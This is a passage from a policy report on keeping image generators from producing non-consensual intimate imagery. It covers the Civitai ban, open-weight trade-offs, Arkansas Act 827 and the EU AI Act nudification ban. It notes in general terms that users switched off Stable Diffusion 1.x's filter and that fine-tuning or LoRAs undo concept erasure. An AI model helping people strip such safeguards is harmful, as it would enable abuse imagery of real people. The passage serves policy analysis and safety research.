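Civitai's ban offers some evidence of how friction affects people who are already motivated. If the 5,000 models that reappeared on Hugging Face are comparable with the 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues counted, about one in seven resurfaced there. More survived elsewhere, including on the site that archives Civitai's content. The ban made the models harder to find but did not eliminate them. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues still found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names contained words often associated with NCII, though such a name does not prove that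 a model is meant for abuse.

The filter in Stable Diffusion 2.x discouraged explicit use of that model, but people continued to use version 1.x, so the total amount of abuse may hardly have changed. A safeguard in a new model reduces abuse only to the extent that the model would otherwise have been better, cheaper or easier to use for abuse than the unsafe models already available. Safeguards are therefore most valuable in a model that greatly improves on its predecessors. They are also more valuable when several leading developers adopt them, because the unsafe alternatives then become outdated.

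Early choices also have lasting effects. Communities build tools, guides and thousands of variants around a popular model, which makes it more useful than a newer rival without them. Kamachee and colleagues note that people still use models trained on the original LAION-5B dataset, even though LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. If a developer waits until the second version of a model to add safeguards, users may prefer the first.

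### The case for open weights

Kamachee and colleagues consider powerful open-weight models probably inevitable, and argue that developers can greatly reduce NCII without giving them up. One co-author works at EleutherAI, which is known for releasing its models openly.

Much of the research on safeguards depends on access to weights. Li and colleagues, for example, erased concepts from copies of Stable Diffusion and found that ordinary fine-tuning undid many of the erasures. With a hosted model, outsiders can usually test only the requests the provider allows, and the provider can change the model before anyone repeats the test.

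Solaiman's main concern about closed models is that they concentrate power. Few organizations can afford the data and computing needed to train a leading model, and many of them are in Western countries. If they alone control access, they decide what everyone else may generate, including in cultures with different views of nudity. The people most affected by these systems rarely work at such companies. Hugging Face, where Solaiman works, benefits commercially from open models, but Solaiman also acknowledges that openness makes safeguards harder to enforce.

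Publishing a model's weights can also help competition, since a small company can build a product on them without training its own model or depending on a larger rival's service. Rules that require long staged releases could weaken this benefit. Kamachee and colleagues warn that such releases burden academics and small developers more than large companies.

Most of these benefits do not require a model that can produce sexual images. Researchers can study a model trained without adult content, and a small company can build an advertising tool on it. A developer can publish a model's weights and still include safeguards, although these are less effective because users can retrain the model.

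Preventing a model from generating non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) can also limit people who want to make consensual adult content. Kamachee and colleagues note that making such content requires nearly the same model abilities as making NCII, and that some countries are likely to protect it as free expression. This conflict is harder to resolve for open-weight models because, unlike a hosted service, they have no dependable way to check for consent before generating intimate images of a real person.

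### Laws that reach the developer's choices

Most laws on sexual deepfakes target the people who make or share them. The federal Take It Down Act in the United States, for example, covers the distribution of intimate images. Arkansas's Act 827, enacted in April 2025, goes further by allowing the state's attorney general to sue the developer or provider of an image generator that someone used to make deepfakes, if the company had no "reasonable safeguards" against them. For open-weight developers, liability depends largely on whether courts consider a removable filter reasonable.

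The European Union's ban on systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images is broader. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the European Commission's November 2025 proposal did not ban nudification. The Council and the Parliament added the ban during negotiations. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

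The amended text, in the EU AI Act's *Prohibited AI Practices* chapter, covers both marketing and using such a system. Read literally, it could ban almost any capable image generator, since most can produce such images under some conditions. The introductory notes to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain how to interpret the ban, narrow it considerably by stating that companies may still develop the technical ability to generate images.

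According to these notes, a company breaks the rule if it markets a system that it intended to make the banned material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material when the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The notes list data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible measures. The law therefore applies to decisions developers make during training, but it does not prescribe a particular technique.

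Measures count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also account for foreseeable workarounds that need no "significant technical modification". Switching off a separate filter, as users did with Stable Diffusion 1.x, seems unlikely to count as significant. Fine-tuning is harder to classify. If regulators regard adding a ready-made LoRA as a minor change, open-weight developers may need safeguards that survive it, which current methods do not reliably provide. Otherwise, filtering or erasure that withstands only prompts may be enough.

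When people find a way around the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. According to the notes, which specifically mention open-source releases, what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. An open-weight developer may therefore have less to do after release than a company that runs its own service. This difference reflects what each can control, but it also reduces the legal pressure on developers who choose a release they cannot reverse.

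The ban applies to AI systems, so responsibility is less clear when one company publishes a model, someone else builds a Space around it and Hugging Face runs that Space. The ban on use binds only what the Act calls deployers, a term that excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity. A private individual who makes NCII of a classmate may therefore fall outside the ban, although criminal law may still apply. Enforcement may also be uneven. The week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).
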